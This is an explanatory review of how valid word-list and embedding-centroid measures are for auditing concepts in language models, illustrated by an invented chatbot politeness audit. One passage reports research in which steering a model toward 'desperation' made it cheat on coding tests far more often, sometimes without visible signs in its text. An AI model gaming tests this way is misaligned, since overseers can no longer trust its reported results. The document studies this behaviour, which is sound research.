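# Validity of Word-List and Embedding-Centroid Measures for Auditing Concepts in Language Models

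## What do these measures claim to show, and what would make them valid?

Word-list measures and embedding-centroid measures turn text into a number that represents a concept such as politeness, anger or evasiveness. Social scientists have long used such scores to study human writing. People who audit language models, the systems behind chatbots, now apply them to the text the models produce and to the numbers the models compute while producing it. These scores are easy to compute, and the calculation always returns a number, but that number may not measure the concept it is named for. The literature calls a measure valid if it measures the concept it is meant to measure.

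Suppose a company replaces its customer-service chatbot and then gets complaints that the new version is less polite. An auditor collects a few thousand replies from each version to compare them.

The simplest measure is a word list. The auditor lists words associated with politeness, such as "please", "thanks" and "sorry", counts how often they occur in each reply relative to its length, and compares the averages for the two versions.

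An embedding-centroid measure can score a reply without exact word matches. A program turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that act as coordinates, so that texts with similar uses lie close together. The auditor averages the embeddings of some clearly polite examples to get the centroid, then scores each reply by how close its embedding is to that point.

Researchers can use the same averaging inside a language model. The model computes another list of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or a piece of one) at each processing layer. Researchers average the activations on texts that express a concept and subtract the average on contrasting texts to get a concept vector. They then measure how far a new activation extends in that vector's direction.

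### Four claims that one score can carry

If the politeness score drops from the old version to the new, the auditor could report any of these:

- The text claim: the new replies contain fewer of the listed words.
- The reader claim: people would find the new replies less polite.
- The representation claim: the model represents politeness less strongly while it writes.
- The state claim: the model is in some condition, such as hostility towards its users.

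The text claim needs only correct counting. Each of the others needs evidence of its own.

Irony shows how the text claim differs from the reader claim. "Thank you for finally reading the manual" contains a polite phrase but is not courteous. *Using natural language processing to analyse text data in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Maarouf and colleagues, 2025) notes that keyword counts are often reliable and easy to interpret but go wrong when writers are ironic. It also warns against conflating words with concepts, since "freedom" can mean different things in different political communities. *ValiTex* (Birkenmaier, Lechner and Wagner, 2023) raises a more basic problem, which is that a text has no single meaning to measure because readers interpret it according to their knowledge and background. An auditor who makes the reader claim therefore has to specify which readers it is about.

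Readers can perceive a concept in a text that the model does not represent, and a model can represent a concept that readers do not perceive. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic extracted concept vectors for 171 emotions from the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then steered the model by adding the "desperate" vector to its activations while it worked on coding tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. Across seven such tasks, the rate of cheating on the tests rose from about 5% at a steering strength of −0.1 to roughly 70% at +0.1, with strength measured as a fraction of the typical activation size. Yet in one steered transcript they examined, the model cheated without any clearly visible sign of desperation in the text. A word list for desperation would have missed it, and a human reader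 presumably would have too.

A score computed from activations can separate emotional texts without showing that the model represents emotion in any interesting sense. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, replaced the activations with static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector whatever its context, and averaged them over each story. A model had written the stories under instructions never to name the emotion or use a synonym. The averages still picked out twelve emotions with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88 (the chance of scoring a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing). Words that tend to appear near "grief" were enough to identify a story about grief. Barenholtz grants that language models beat this baseline on several tests and that it has no bearing on steering results, so the finding sets a minimum that evidence from activations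 has to exceed but doesn't refute the claim that models represent emotion.

The claim that these measures reveal the model's own state is the furthest from the evidence. In one of the Anthropic tests, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. When the dose in the message changes from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector becomes more active in late layers as the model processes the user's words. The user is not terrified, and the increase does not establish that the model is. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret it as an assessment of the situation. Their vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, and the same directions represent emotions for any speaker.

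The researchers also looked for a more persistent emotional state by training a classifier on dialogues in which characters hid their emotion or talked about something else. It chose the right emotion out of fifteen between 39% and 83% of the time, compared with under 7% for guessing. But on natural documents, the passages with the highest scores had little discernible emotional content, and the researchers declined to treat the classifier as evidence of a persistent state. They also stress that their results do not imply felt emotion. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a philosophical reading of the same work, likewise interprets the evidence as being about emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions.

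The company with the complaints can ignore most of this. It needs the reader claim, which is also the easiest one to collect good evidence for.

### Constructs, criteria and the kinds of validity

A construct is a concept, such as politeness, that a measure should capture but that nobody can observe directly. In *The Measurement Revolution?*, a review for economists, Dell and Rambachan (2026) distinguish between defining a construct precisely enough to apply and then running a procedure that implements the definition. Either step can fail. An auditor might define a polite reply as one that thanks the user and apologises for problems, which leaves out condescension. Or the definition might be fine but the word list might lack "apologies". Improving the procedure would fix only the second problem.

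Criterion validity is a measure's agreement with an independent standard, called the criterion. For politeness, the obvious criterion is the judgement of readers who don't know which version wrote each reply. *Text Psychometrics* (Low, Mair and colleagues) divides criterion validity by timing. A politeness score has concurrent validity if it matches ratings of the same reply, and prospective validity if it is associated with whether the customer later files a complaint.

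Criterion validity can't be tested for some constructs because there is no established gold standard to compare the measure against. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) grades the evidence on properties such as situational awareness, and leaves criterion validity out of its framework for this reason. The representation and state claims have much the same problem, since nobody has, for example, a list of moments when a model was truly desperate.

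Content validity is the extent to which a measure covers the different ways a construct can be expressed. Low and colleagues point out that a classifier for eating and body-image concerns can reach high accuracy while missing the word "anorexia" if that word is rare in the test set. Similarly, a politeness list made up of "please" and "thanks" misses softened refusals such as "I'm afraid that won't be possible", but its accuracy may still be high.

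Convergent validity means that different measures of the same construct agree. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains, for model benchmarks, that several measures of one construct should share a signal while each has its own errors. The errors aren't fully separate if the auditor builds the centroid by averaging the embeddings of the words on the list. The two scores will then agree partly because they start from the same words, so their agreement is weak evidence of validity. Two measures can also agree closely when both are invalid.

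A measure has discriminant validity if it does not correlate strongly with measures of different properties. A politeness score that mostly follows formality or length lacks it. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on language-model benchmarks, says that results should correlate "with, and only with, tests for similar phenomena".

A discriminant check can pass merely because of how the vectors were built. Barenholtz re-examines a "pain" vector that Tagliabue and colleagues extracted from 25 models. Its cosine with the vector for fear was only 0.12 (1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated), which seemed to show that the models represent pain and fear separately. But Tagliabue and colleagues had built the pain vector by subtracting a set of contrasting sentences that included fearful ones, which removed much of the overlap. When they rebuilt the vectors against a neutral baseline, the cosine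 was 0.58 with fear and 0.77 with negative emotion.

The idea that a pattern of such relationships can validate a construct goes back to the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl in 1955. Critics such as Denny Borsboom and colleagues hold that a measure is valid when changes in the attribute cause changes in the score, and that correlations with other tests don't establish this. Low and colleagues suggest an experiment that would test for such an effect. It would randomly assign people to a relaxing or a stressful task, have them write about how they feel, and check whether a text measure of anxiety changes. For the chatbot, the auditor could have writers produce courteous and curt versions of the same answer. The Tylenol test partly follows this design, since it changes one number and keeps the wording the same, and averaged word vectors can't easily account for its result. It is therefore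 stronger evidence for the representation claim than sorting stories by emotion.

### Reading the accuracy figures

Studies report agreement with a criterion in several ways, and a small table shows how they differ. In this invented example, readers judged 100 chatbot replies and the auditor counted the listed words in each.

| Listed words in the reply | Readers say polite | Readers say not polite | Total |
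|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 42 | 50 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| 2 | 20 | 6 | 26 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Suppose readers judge 40 replies polite. An auditor flags the 50 replies that contain at least one listed word, and 32 of them are among the polite ones. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are polite, 32/50 or 0.64. Recall is the share of polite replies that are flagged, 32/40 or 0.80. Requiring two listed words raises precision to 20/26, about 0.77, but lowers recall to 20/40, or 0.50.

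Correlation and AUROC need no cut-off. The correlation between the word count and the readers' verdict (1 for polite, 0 for not) is 0.53, on a scale from −1 to 1. AUROC compares every polite reply with every impolite one, for 2,400 pairs in total. The polite reply has the higher count in 1,584 pairs, and the two tie in 600. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 1,884/2,400, or 0.785.

None of these figures settles the audit question, which is about a difference between versions. Suppose the share of polite replies falls from 40% to 10% in the new version, while the rule still flags 80% of polite replies and 30% of the others. The share of flagged replies then falls from 50% to 35%, only half the real drop of 30 points. Precision also falls, to 0.23, even though the word list is the same.

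A worse case is a new version that is exactly as polite as the old one but expresses politeness in different words, so that recall drops from 0.80 to 0.50. The rule then flags 38% of replies, and the auditor wrongly reports a 12-point drop in politeness.

### Reliability

A measure is reliable if it gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. This consistency can be over time, across raters, across the items of a test, or across two versions of the test. A word list is perfectly reliable in one sense, because a second count of the same text gives the same number, but two auditors who each write their own politeness list may still get different results.

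A measure can give consistent results that are wrong. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) had an AI judge score clinical plans for nineteen rheumatology cases twice. The two runs agreed well, with intraclass correlations of 0.83 and 0.77 for the judge's two scores (1 is perfect agreement). It remains unclear whether the scores track the quality of care. There is some reason for doubt, because the judge ranked experts' plans above AI plans on one score but level with or below them on the other.

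Concept vectors slightly complicate the textbook rule that a measure must be reliable to be valid. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov et al., 2026) built vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception, from stories written by language models. Vectors built from only eight stories per side sorted unseen stories from the same pool with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93, but two such vectors for the same pair, built from separate sets of stories, had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. The cosine rose to between 0.91 and 0.93 with 128 stories per side, and passed 0.99 when the two vectors were built from separate halves of the full set of 1,000.

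This is probably because activations have thousands of dimensions, so many different directions can separate the same two sets of stories. Two auditors with eight examples each could both report respectable accuracy and then disagree about the chatbot's replies, which are very different from the stories. Reports of a concept vector's accuracy should also include a measure of the vector's stability.

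### Validity belongs to a use

The dominant view in measurement theory is that validity belongs to the inferences people draw from a test's scores in a given context, not to the test itself. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) applies this view to generative AI. Under this view, a politeness list can be valid for one use and not for another. The invented chatbot's word list is tolerable for finding polite replies within the old version, but useless for comparing two versions that express politeness differently.

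Borsboom disagrees here too, and treats the link between attribute and score as independent of how the score is used. The dispute changes little in practice for text, because no theory of language guarantees that a given list or centroid works, so the case for using one depends on how it has performed. Birkenmaier and colleagues conclude that researchers must validate a measure each time they apply it to a new empirical context, and a new chatbot version is arguably a new context.

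Social scientists who treat text as data faced these validity questions early, around the time the tools were developed, because they usually used words to measure something else, such as attitudes, moods or personality traits. Low and colleagues trace the history of both kinds of measure. In 1934 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed plotting personality adjectives as vectors, with similar traits pointing the same way. In the 1960s a program named the General Inquirer used early commercial computers to count words from lists that stood for psychological constructs.

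That record is long, but it is not a model of good practice. Low and colleagues describe a double standard in which psychologists would never publish a questionnaire without checking several kinds of validity and reliability, but accept text measures tested only on how well they predict human labels. Birkenmaier and colleagues reviewed studies that did validate their text measures and found that only 9% of the validation steps came with a statement of what kind of evidence they provided.

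## How closely do word-list scores match human judgement?

A word-list score comes from a short calculation. A program tokenises the text, which means splitting it into words, usually in lower case. It matches each word against the list, gives each match a weight, adds up the weights and, in most versions, divides by the length of the text. For a text of N words the score is

(w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N) / N

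where each w is the weight of one word, and words that aren't on the list have a weight of 0.

Here is the calculation for three chatbot replies, using a politeness list of "please", "thanks" and "sorry" with a weight of 1 each.

| Reply | Words | Matches | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thanks for waiting, and sorry about the delay." | 8 | 2 | 0.25 |
| "Your refund will arrive on Friday." | 6 | 0 | 0 |
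| "Please stop wasting my time." | 5 | 1 | 0.20 |

Most readers would call "Please stop wasting my time" the rudest of the three, but its word-list score is nearly as high as the apology's and well above that of the neutral refund notice.

The error follows from two assumptions behind these scores, which Chan, Bajjalieh and colleagues (2021) identify in *Four best practices for measuring news sentiment using ‘off-the-shelf’ dictionaries*. The bag-of-words assumption is that word order doesn't matter, so "time my wasting stop please" also gets 0.20. The additivity assumption is that more listed words mean more of the concept, so "Please, please, please stop" scores 0.75, three times as high as the apology. Chan and colleagues give the example of a sentiment list that the computer scientists Minqing Hu and Bing Liu built for product reviews, which includes "trump" as a positive word. After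 a program converts the text to lowercase, "Trump is bad" scores as neutral and "Hillary is bad" as negative.

### How the lists differ

In a binary list, a word either belongs to a category or doesn't. The General Inquirer, a 1960s program, has positive and negative categories, and many users report the raw number of matches. Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), the most widely used tool of this kind, reports the percentage of a text's words that fall into categories such as anger or sadness.

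Rated lists give each word a number. Affective Norms for English Words (ANEW) rates 1,030 words from 1 to 9 on three scales: unpleasant to pleasant, calm to excited, and controlled to dominated. Some users total the ratings of the matched words, and others average them. If readers had rated "thanks" 3, "sorry" 2 and "please" 1 for politeness, the apology would average 2.5 and the rude reply 1. That is an improvement, but the refund notice would have no score because it has no matches. The NRC Word-Emotion Association Lexicon also comes from people's judgements of words, collected by crowdsourcing, but it sorts words into emotions such as joy and fear. Users count the matches as they would with a binary list.

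Other tools add rules for context. VADER, designed for social media, reverses a word's value after "not" and strengthens it after "very". The Lexicoder Sentiment Dictionary, made for political news, has separate entries for negated words, and a companion script removes phrases such as "good bye" that would otherwise count as positive. Rules like these would correct the score for "I'm not sorry" but not for "Please stop wasting my time", which contains no negation.

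Researchers also disagree somewhat about what word counts measure. LIWC's developers hold that a writer's words are evidence of the writer's psychological state. Hu and Liu designed their list to extract opinions about products. Chan and colleagues claim to measure only "emotions expressed in a text", partly because a news article is often the work of several people and has no single author whose mood it could express.

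### Agreement with human coders

Economic news should be an easy case for sentiment lists, because nearly everyone agrees that rising unemployment is bad and rising incomes are good. In *What's the Tone?*, Boukes, van de Velde and colleagues (2020) used economic news to test seven word-list tools in Dutch. 22 student coders judged the tone towards the economy in newspaper and website articles from February to July 2015, which gave 4,640 usable headlines and 1,426 usable full texts.

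Five of the tools were ready-made. Two were Dutch versions of LIWC and ANEW (the latter called DANEW). SentiStrength is a rule-based tool for short social media posts, Pattern takes its word values from 14,000 online book reviews, and Polyglot extends a set of English sentiment words to other languages through synonyms and translations. The researchers also counted the word "recession" and, separately, tried a list of 65 words about hope and fear that Damstra and Boukes had made for economic news.

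They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce. By convention, 0.80 is reliable and 0.667 is the minimum for tentative conclusions. The human coders reached 0.80 with each other on headlines and 0.69 on full texts. The tools' agreement with the coders was much lower:

| Tool | Headlines | Full texts |
|---|---|---|
| LIWC | 0.23 | 0.35 |
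| Polyglot | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Damstra and Boukes (65 words) | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| SentiStrength | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| DANEW | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Pattern | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| "Recession" | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Average of LIWC, Polyglot, SentiStrength and DANEW | 0.30 | 0.32 |

The share of headlines each tool got right is even less flattering. The "recession" count called all but six headlines neutral, and since 43% of the headlines were neutral, it was right 43% of the time. LIWC, the most accurate tool by this measure, was right 48% of the time. (And of the six headlines that did contain "recession", coders had judged only a third negative.)

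LIWC's errors were mostly omissions. The coders agreed with 62% of its negative labels, but it found only 19% of the headlines they had judged negative. Polyglot found 37% of them but raised more false alarms. On full texts, every tool did badly at recognising neutral articles. Long articles contain many emotional words whatever their tone.

Boukes and colleagues found that DANEW and Pattern did better on headlines than on full texts, LIWC and the 65-word list did better on full texts, and SentiStrength and Polyglot did not differ significantly between the two. The 65 words rarely occur in headlines, which is presumably why that list did so poorly on them. The researchers had expected better results on headlines because several of the tools were designed for short texts and a headline usually has one subject.

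The tools also disagreed with each other. LIWC, Polyglot and DANEW agreed most, with alphas between 0.28 and 0.36. SentiStrength and Pattern were close to unrelated, at 0.09 on headlines and 0.07 on full texts. Two researchers who picked different tools could easily reach different conclusions from the same articles.

The tools and coders disagreed partly because they measured different things. The coders judged how a text described the economy, while the tools scored every word in it, including words on unrelated subjects such as a chief executive's divorce. The alphas also depend on the cut-offs the researchers used to divide each continuous score into negative, neutral and positive. But the cut-offs can't explain much of the gap, because the correlation between the continuous scores and the coders' judgements was at most 0.37 for single articles. The difference in what was measured is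 harder to rule out as an explanation, but an auditor would face the same problem. For example, a politeness list will count the "thanks" in an email that a chatbot drafts on a user's behalf as if the chatbot had thanked the user.

*The Validity of Sentiment Analysis* (Van Atteveldt, Van der Velden and Boukes, 2021), a follow-up study of Dutch economic headlines, found that trained coders and crowd workers measured sentiment best. Machine learning came next, with deep learning ahead of older techniques, and none of the word lists came close to acceptable validity. The published data set, *ecosent*, has 6,322 headlines, including a gold-standard test set. The gap between people and machine learning reflects the models of that time. *grafzahl* (2023) re-ran earlier analyses with a newer type of model and reported large gains. The result for word lists has not dated in the same way, because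 the lists are fixed.

### Thirty-seven scores for one newspaper

Chan and colleagues compared word-list scores with each other rather than with human coding, reasoning that the scores should agree if they measure one construct. They computed 37 scores from eight word lists for each of the 2,246,177 articles that the *New York Times* published between June 1980 and January 2006. Earlier researchers had used most of these lists to measure the sentiment of news.

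The scores mostly didn't agree with each other. The median correlation was 0.067 between pairs of positive scores and 0.096 between pairs of negative ones, and some positive scores were negatively correlated with each other. The General Inquirer's positive and negative scores, which should move in opposite directions if they measure tone, had a correlation of 0.85.

The medians make the better lists look worse than they are. Ten of the 37 scores come from the Moral Foundations Dictionary, which was designed to study moral values such as loyalty and purity, and more than half of the pairs in each group include at least one of these scores. Low agreement between a loyalty score and a happiness score is unsurprising, and it is stronger evidence against the researchers' use of the loyalty score to measure sentiment than against the happiness list.

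Chan and colleagues then ran a factor analysis to find the single underlying dimension that explains the most variation across the 37 scores. That dimension had a correlation of −0.933 with article length (the minus sign is arbitrary), so the scores had word count in common more than sentiment.

To find out how much damage this could do, the team deliberately p-hacked, which means trying analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. They hypothesised that unusually positive or negative news precedes unusually high or low approval ratings for the US president. They averaged each score by day and ran a Granger test, which checks whether past values of one series improve predictions of a second series beyond what the second's own past values provide. They allowed for delays of up to 30 days.

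Nine of the 37 scores had a statistically significant association with approval at the usual 5% threshold. They were LIWC's scores for positive emotion, anger and anxiety, the General Inquirer's positive score, the Hu and Liu score, one of Lexicoder's two scores, and the Moral Foundations scores for harm, betrayal and subversion. A researcher could have published any of these nine results without mentioning the 28 scores that failed.

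Article length also predicted approval (p < 0.001), with stronger statistical evidence than most of the scores. Chan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that newspapers run longer articles when an issue is prominent. Six of the nine scores that predicted approval did not account for length. When the team divided these six by article length, only the harm score remained significant.

Nearly all the words in the one score that survived the correction for length are about war and conflict, such as "war", "attack" and "suffering". It probably measures topic, specifically how much conflict was in the news. Earlier research has found that conflicts affect presidential approval, as when the public rallies round a leader.

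The three LIWC scores are harder to explain away, because LIWC already divides by length, and they may reflect a real relationship. But 37 independent tests of a false hypothesis would produce about two significant results on average, and at least one 85% of the time. Chan and colleagues show that the 37 scores can't all be valid measures of sentiment, but they decline to say which ones fail because they have no independent standard for how news and approval should be related.

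They advise settling on one list before the analysis and not using a second list as a robustness check. An auditor can still combine several tools under this advice by fixing the combination in advance and reporting only that result. In the table above, an average of four tools agreed with coders on headlines slightly better than any single tool did. But Boukes and colleagues hadn't fully fixed that combination in advance. They left out Pattern because it had performed badly on the same data, so the advantage of combining may be a little smaller than it looks.

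### Why length makes lists agree

The General Inquirer scores in this study are raw counts, so they tend to rise with article length. If 3% of the words in every newspaper article were positive and 2% were negative, a 100-word article would have three positive words and two negative ones, and a 1,000-word article would have thirty and twenty. The two counts would rise and fall together across articles, even though every article had the same tone.

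The published correlations allow a rough check on how much length explains the agreement between the positive and negative scores. The positive score correlated with length at 0.919 and the negative score at 0.868. If length were the only link between the two scores, their correlation would be the product of these numbers, 0.80. The observed correlation was 0.85. Holding length constant leaves a partial correlation of about 0.27, which is believable for articles that report both triumphs and disasters.

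Likewise, if an auditor scored chatbot replies with a politeness list and a list of formal words, the two scores could correlate strongly only because the replies vary in length.

Dividing scores by length weakens their link with length but doesn't always remove it. When Chan and colleagues repeated the factor analysis with length-adjusted versions of the General Inquirer and Moral Foundations scores, the link between the main dimension and length became much weaker. However, NRC's positive score was already adjusted for length and still had a correlation of −0.23 with length.

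Dividing by length can also introduce an error. Suppose the old chatbot writes 50-word replies and the new one writes 100-word replies because it gives fuller instructions, and each reply contains one "thanks". The rate drops from 2% to 1%, but customers have received the same courtesy. Dividing by length makes sense if politeness is spread through a text, as formality is, but less sense if one word of thanks is enough. Neither the raw count nor the rate is right in general, so an auditor should also compare replies of similar length.

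An adjusted score of zero doesn't mean that a text is neutral. If a list has more common words on its positive side than on its negative side, ordinary text will score slightly above zero. The neutral point has to come from texts that people have judged neutral.

### The case for word lists

The main argument for word lists is that anyone can read them. Chan and colleagues worked out what the harm score was measuring by looking at its words, and anyone who opens the file can see the "trump" problem. An equivalent mistake in a neural network is much harder to find. Another auditor can also repeat the count years later, provided the first one recorded the processing steps and the edition of the list (LIWC has had several).

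Word lists can also work well when they are built and tested for the task. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that some developers found very strong agreement with human judgement in the settings their lists were made for. In the Dutch study, the 65-word list nearly matched Polyglot on full articles, although Polyglot covers the 100,000 most frequent words of a language. Extra words help only if they are relevant; otherwise they add noise. In finance, *Towards Financial Sentiment Analysis in a South African Landscape* (2021) reports that accuracy on headlines improved by 47% after the word lists were adapted. *Sentiment analysis of economic text* (Barbaglia, Consoli and colleagues, 2024) also proposes a list made for economic writing.

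Testing a word list against human judgement takes back some of the labour the list saves. Chan and colleagues cite a simulation study that recommends hand-coding at least 1% of the material. For their newspaper archive, that would mean 22,461 articles, which is more than enough to train a machine-learning classifier instead. This problem mostly disappears for a smaller archive of about 19,000 articles, where 1% is only 194. A few thousand chatbot replies are closer to the smaller case, but 1% of those would be too few to support firm conclusions, so the auditor should code a larger share.

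Öhman, in *The Validity of Lexicon-based Sentiment Analysis in Interdisciplinary Research*, argues that a list's accuracy should be judged by its usefulness. An indicator that the Dutch central bank (DNB) built from positive and negative words in about a million newspaper articles gives this view some support. DNB's *Measuring the state of the economy using words from newspapers* (2021) reports that the indicator can reduce the error of short-term growth forecasts by 10% to 15%. That is useful to a forecaster whether the indicator captures tone or just the amount of news about bankruptcies.

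An auditor needs to care whether word-list scores match human judgement, because the audit's conclusion is about politeness itself. Agreement with readers is a different question from usefulness, and *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI* (2026) tests each one, comparing its sentiment measures with expert annotations and then with company earnings.

### Averaging over many texts

Öhman also argues that word lists work better at coarser levels, such as a monthly average, than on single texts. Audits usually compare averages, so if this is right, many of the weak scores above would be less of a problem for them.

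A word list will score some articles too high and others too low. If these errors are random, they tend to cancel out in an average, and averaging 100 articles reduces the variance of the random error to a hundredth of what it was. But averaging also smooths out the real differences between articles, so the correlation with human judgement improves only if the groups of articles being averaged differ from one another.

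How much averaging raises the correlation depends heavily on how much the weeks differ in tone. On single articles in the Dutch full texts, LIWC scores had a correlation of 0.37 with human judgement. Averaging them over the roughly 65 articles in each week would leave the correlation at 0.37 if the weeks differed in tone only by chance. It would rise to about 0.63 if differences between weeks accounted for just 5% of the variation in tone and the errors were independent.

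LIWC's correlation with the coders on full texts rose from 0.37 for single articles to 0.53 for daily averages and 0.59 for weekly averages. The 65-word list's correlation rose from 0.26 to 0.63. These are real improvements, but a correlation of 0.6 across only 22 weeks is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.24 to 0.82.

Other tools gained nothing on full texts. Pattern went from 0.11 to 0.09, and DANEW from 0.18 to −0.15. Boukes and colleagues conclude that averaging helps only if a tool's scores already agree reasonably well with people's. These tools' errors may also not have been independent. If a single story dominates a week's news and a tool mis-scores its vocabulary, the scores for every article about that story will be wrong in the same direction.

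Averaging cannot remove an error that the texts share. Chan and colleagues averaged about 240 articles per day over more than 25 years, and article length still influenced the averages. Averaging would not cancel the harm score's errors either, since every war story raises the score.

A larger sample can therefore make an audit more misleading. In the earlier example, the new chatbot is exactly as polite as the old one but uses different words, so the list flags 38% of its replies instead of 50%. With 100 replies from each version, the 95% margin of error on that 12-point difference is about 14 points, and a careful auditor would report no clear change. With 10,000 replies from each, the margin shrinks to about 1.4 points, and the same auditor would confidently report a drop in politeness even though politeness had not changed.

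## What happens when words change meaning between contexts?

The errors that remain after averaging often arise because texts use a listed word differently from the people who made the list. This can happen in four ways.

| Failure | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Polysemy | "trump" | The word has several meanings in the same kind of text, here a verb for beating a rival and a surname. |
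| Domain shift | "liability" | Another meaning dominates in a new kind of text. A liability is a drawback in conversation but an ordinary debt in company accounts. |
| Pragmatic shift | "please" | The word keeps its meaning but affects the reader differently. It softens a question and can sharpen an order. |
| Drift | "cell" | Usage changes over the years. The word once suggested prisons and biology, and now it often means a phone. |

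Deleting a word from a list is a better repair for domain shift than for polysemy. An auditor who deletes "liability" from a negative list before scoring company accounts loses almost nothing useful. Deleting "trump" from a positive list before scoring political news excludes the surname from the count, but also excludes uses of the verb as praise.

### Polysemy

The "trump" error that Chan and colleagues noticed involves a single word. *Choosing the Right Words* (Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2013) measured how common such errors are. The researchers drew 1,000 Facebook posts that contained a word from LIWC's positive or negative emotion lists, and three judges decided whether the word added to that emotion in its sentence.

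The judges, by majority vote, rated 70.4% of the matches as correct. They were lenient, since they accepted "happy" in "Happy New Year" as a sign of positive emotion.

An annotator then sorted a sample of 100 wrong matches by cause. Just over half came from ambiguity. LIWC counts "play" as positive, for example, but people also go to see a play and play videos on a console. Negation, as in "Don't be afraid to fail", was a less common cause. A few errors came from wildcards, which let one entry cover several forms of a word. The entry "numb*" also matches "number", so a post thanking someone for a phone number counted as negative.

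Precision can be much lower in other kinds of text. Schwartz and colleagues cite an earlier study of a breast cancer support group in which LIWC found 88% of the emotional words, but only 31% of its matches conveyed the emotion. The two studies used different coding rules, so the kind of text may not explain the whole gap. Static word embeddings have the same problem because they blend all of a word's senses into one vector.

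### Domain shift in company filings

Finance researchers used to score the tone of business texts with the General Inquirer's list of negative words, often called the Harvard list. *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?* (Loughran and McDonald, 2011) checked how well that list suits 10-Ks, the yearly reports filed by companies listed on US stock exchanges. It counted the list's words, with inflected forms added, in 50,115 filings from 1994 to 2008.

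Words that are not usually negative in finance made up 73.8% of all matches. Six of them ("tax", "costs", "capital", "cost", "expense" and "expenses") accounted for more than a fifth of the total. "Vice" was also common, mostly because it appears in the job title "vice-president".

Loughran and McDonald decided which words are negative in finance, so the 73.8% reflects their judgement rather than a survey of investors. Few people would dispute counting "vice" as an error, but they also count "risk", which some readers of a 10-K would presumably find negative.

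Some words on the Harvard negative list, such as "costs", appear in nearly every company filing and mostly add noise. Others are a bigger problem because they identify an industry. "Mine" was the most common negative word in the filings of coal and precious-metal companies, and "cancer" ranked tenth in those of drug makers. In the 1999 filing of Coeur d'Alene Mines, "mine" alone accounted for over a quarter of the negative matches. A researcher who used the list to compare industries would partly be measuring what the companies sell.

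To build a replacement, Loughran and McDonald listed every word in the 10-Ks filed over the same years. They examined each word that occurred in at least 5% of the documents, kept those whose most likely use in business was negative, and added inflections. Their list has 2,337 words, of which 1,121 are also on the expanded Harvard list. The words that are not on the Harvard list include "felony", "litigation" and "misstatement". They left out "increase" and "decrease", because a decrease is bad in revenue but good in costs.

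They could instead have used the data to pick out the few words most strongly associated with falling share prices, but decided against it because managers would learn to avoid a short list of words.

#### What they tested it against

Loughran and McDonald checked whether the scores were associated with events that should accompany bad news, rather than asking people to rate the tone of the filings. The main one was the company's share return, relative to the market, over the four days starting on the filing date.

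They sorted the filings into five groups by their share of negative words. With the new list, returns fell steadily from the least negative group to the most negative. The Harvard list showed no consistent pattern. After controls for company size, industry and other factors, the association with returns was statistically significant for the new list (t = −2.64) but not for the Harvard list (t = −1.35). Values beyond about ±2 usually count as significant.

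The new list was also associated with later disclosures of serious weaknesses in accounting controls, while the Harvard list was not. Neither list was significantly associated with fraud lawsuits, but both were associated with higher trading volume and more volatile share prices. All of these effects are small, and the regressions explained only about 2.5% of the variation in returns.

The new list's advantage on returns disappeared when Loughran and McDonald changed how they counted. Instead of giving each match the same weight, they gave a word in a document the weight

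(1 + log tf) / (1 + log a) × log(N / df)

where tf is how often the word occurs in the document, a is the document's average word count, N is the number of documents and df is the number that contain the word. The last factor is about 0.1 for a word found in 90% of filings and 4.6 for a word found in 1%. Words like "costs" and "tax" therefore almost vanish without anyone deleting them.

With these weights, the Harvard list was about as strongly associated with returns (t = −3.16) as the new list (t = −3.11). The new list clearly performed better only for fraud lawsuits. Loughran and McDonald still recommend their own list because words on the Harvard list can act as proxies for industry.

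This result casts more doubt on the new list as a predictor of returns than on the criticism of the Harvard list as a measure of tone. Returns depend on many things besides tone, so the two lists can predict them equally well even though the Harvard list counts the "vice" in "vice-president" as negative.

The new list's advantage over the Harvard list was also smaller outside 10-Ks. In a large archive of company news, the new list's correlation with same-day returns was −0.044, compared with −0.039 for the Harvard list.

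Diction, a commercial program that researchers also used to score business documents, has similar problems to the Harvard list. In *The Use of Word Lists in Textual Analysis*, Loughran and McDonald (2015) judged that about 83% of Diction's optimistic words and 70% of its pessimistic words in a large 10-K sample were probably misclassified. The optimistic words included "security" and "authority". "Not" and "no" made up over 45% of the pessimistic matches.

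### Pragmatic shift in requests

Politeness depends heavily on how a writer uses a word, and the best-known evidence comes from the Stanford Politeness Corpus. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013) collected its requests from Wikipedia editors writing to each other and from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, for *A Computational Approach to Politeness with Application to Social Factors*. Each request had exactly two sentences, the second ending in a question mark, which kept lengths similar.

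Five people rated each request on a slider from "very impolite" to "very polite", imagining that a co-worker had emailed it. The researchers adjusted the ratings for how each person used the slider and averaged them. This gave scores for 4,353 Wikipedia requests and 6,604 from Stack Exchange, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.7.

They then looked for politeness strategies in the Wikipedia requests and averaged the scores of the requests that used each one.

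| Strategy | Example | Average politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | "I really appreciate that you've done them." | 0.87 |
| "Please" inside a sentence | "Could you please say more" | 0.49 |
| "Could" or "would" | "Could/Would you" | 0.47 |
| Apology | "Sorry to bother you" | 0.36 |
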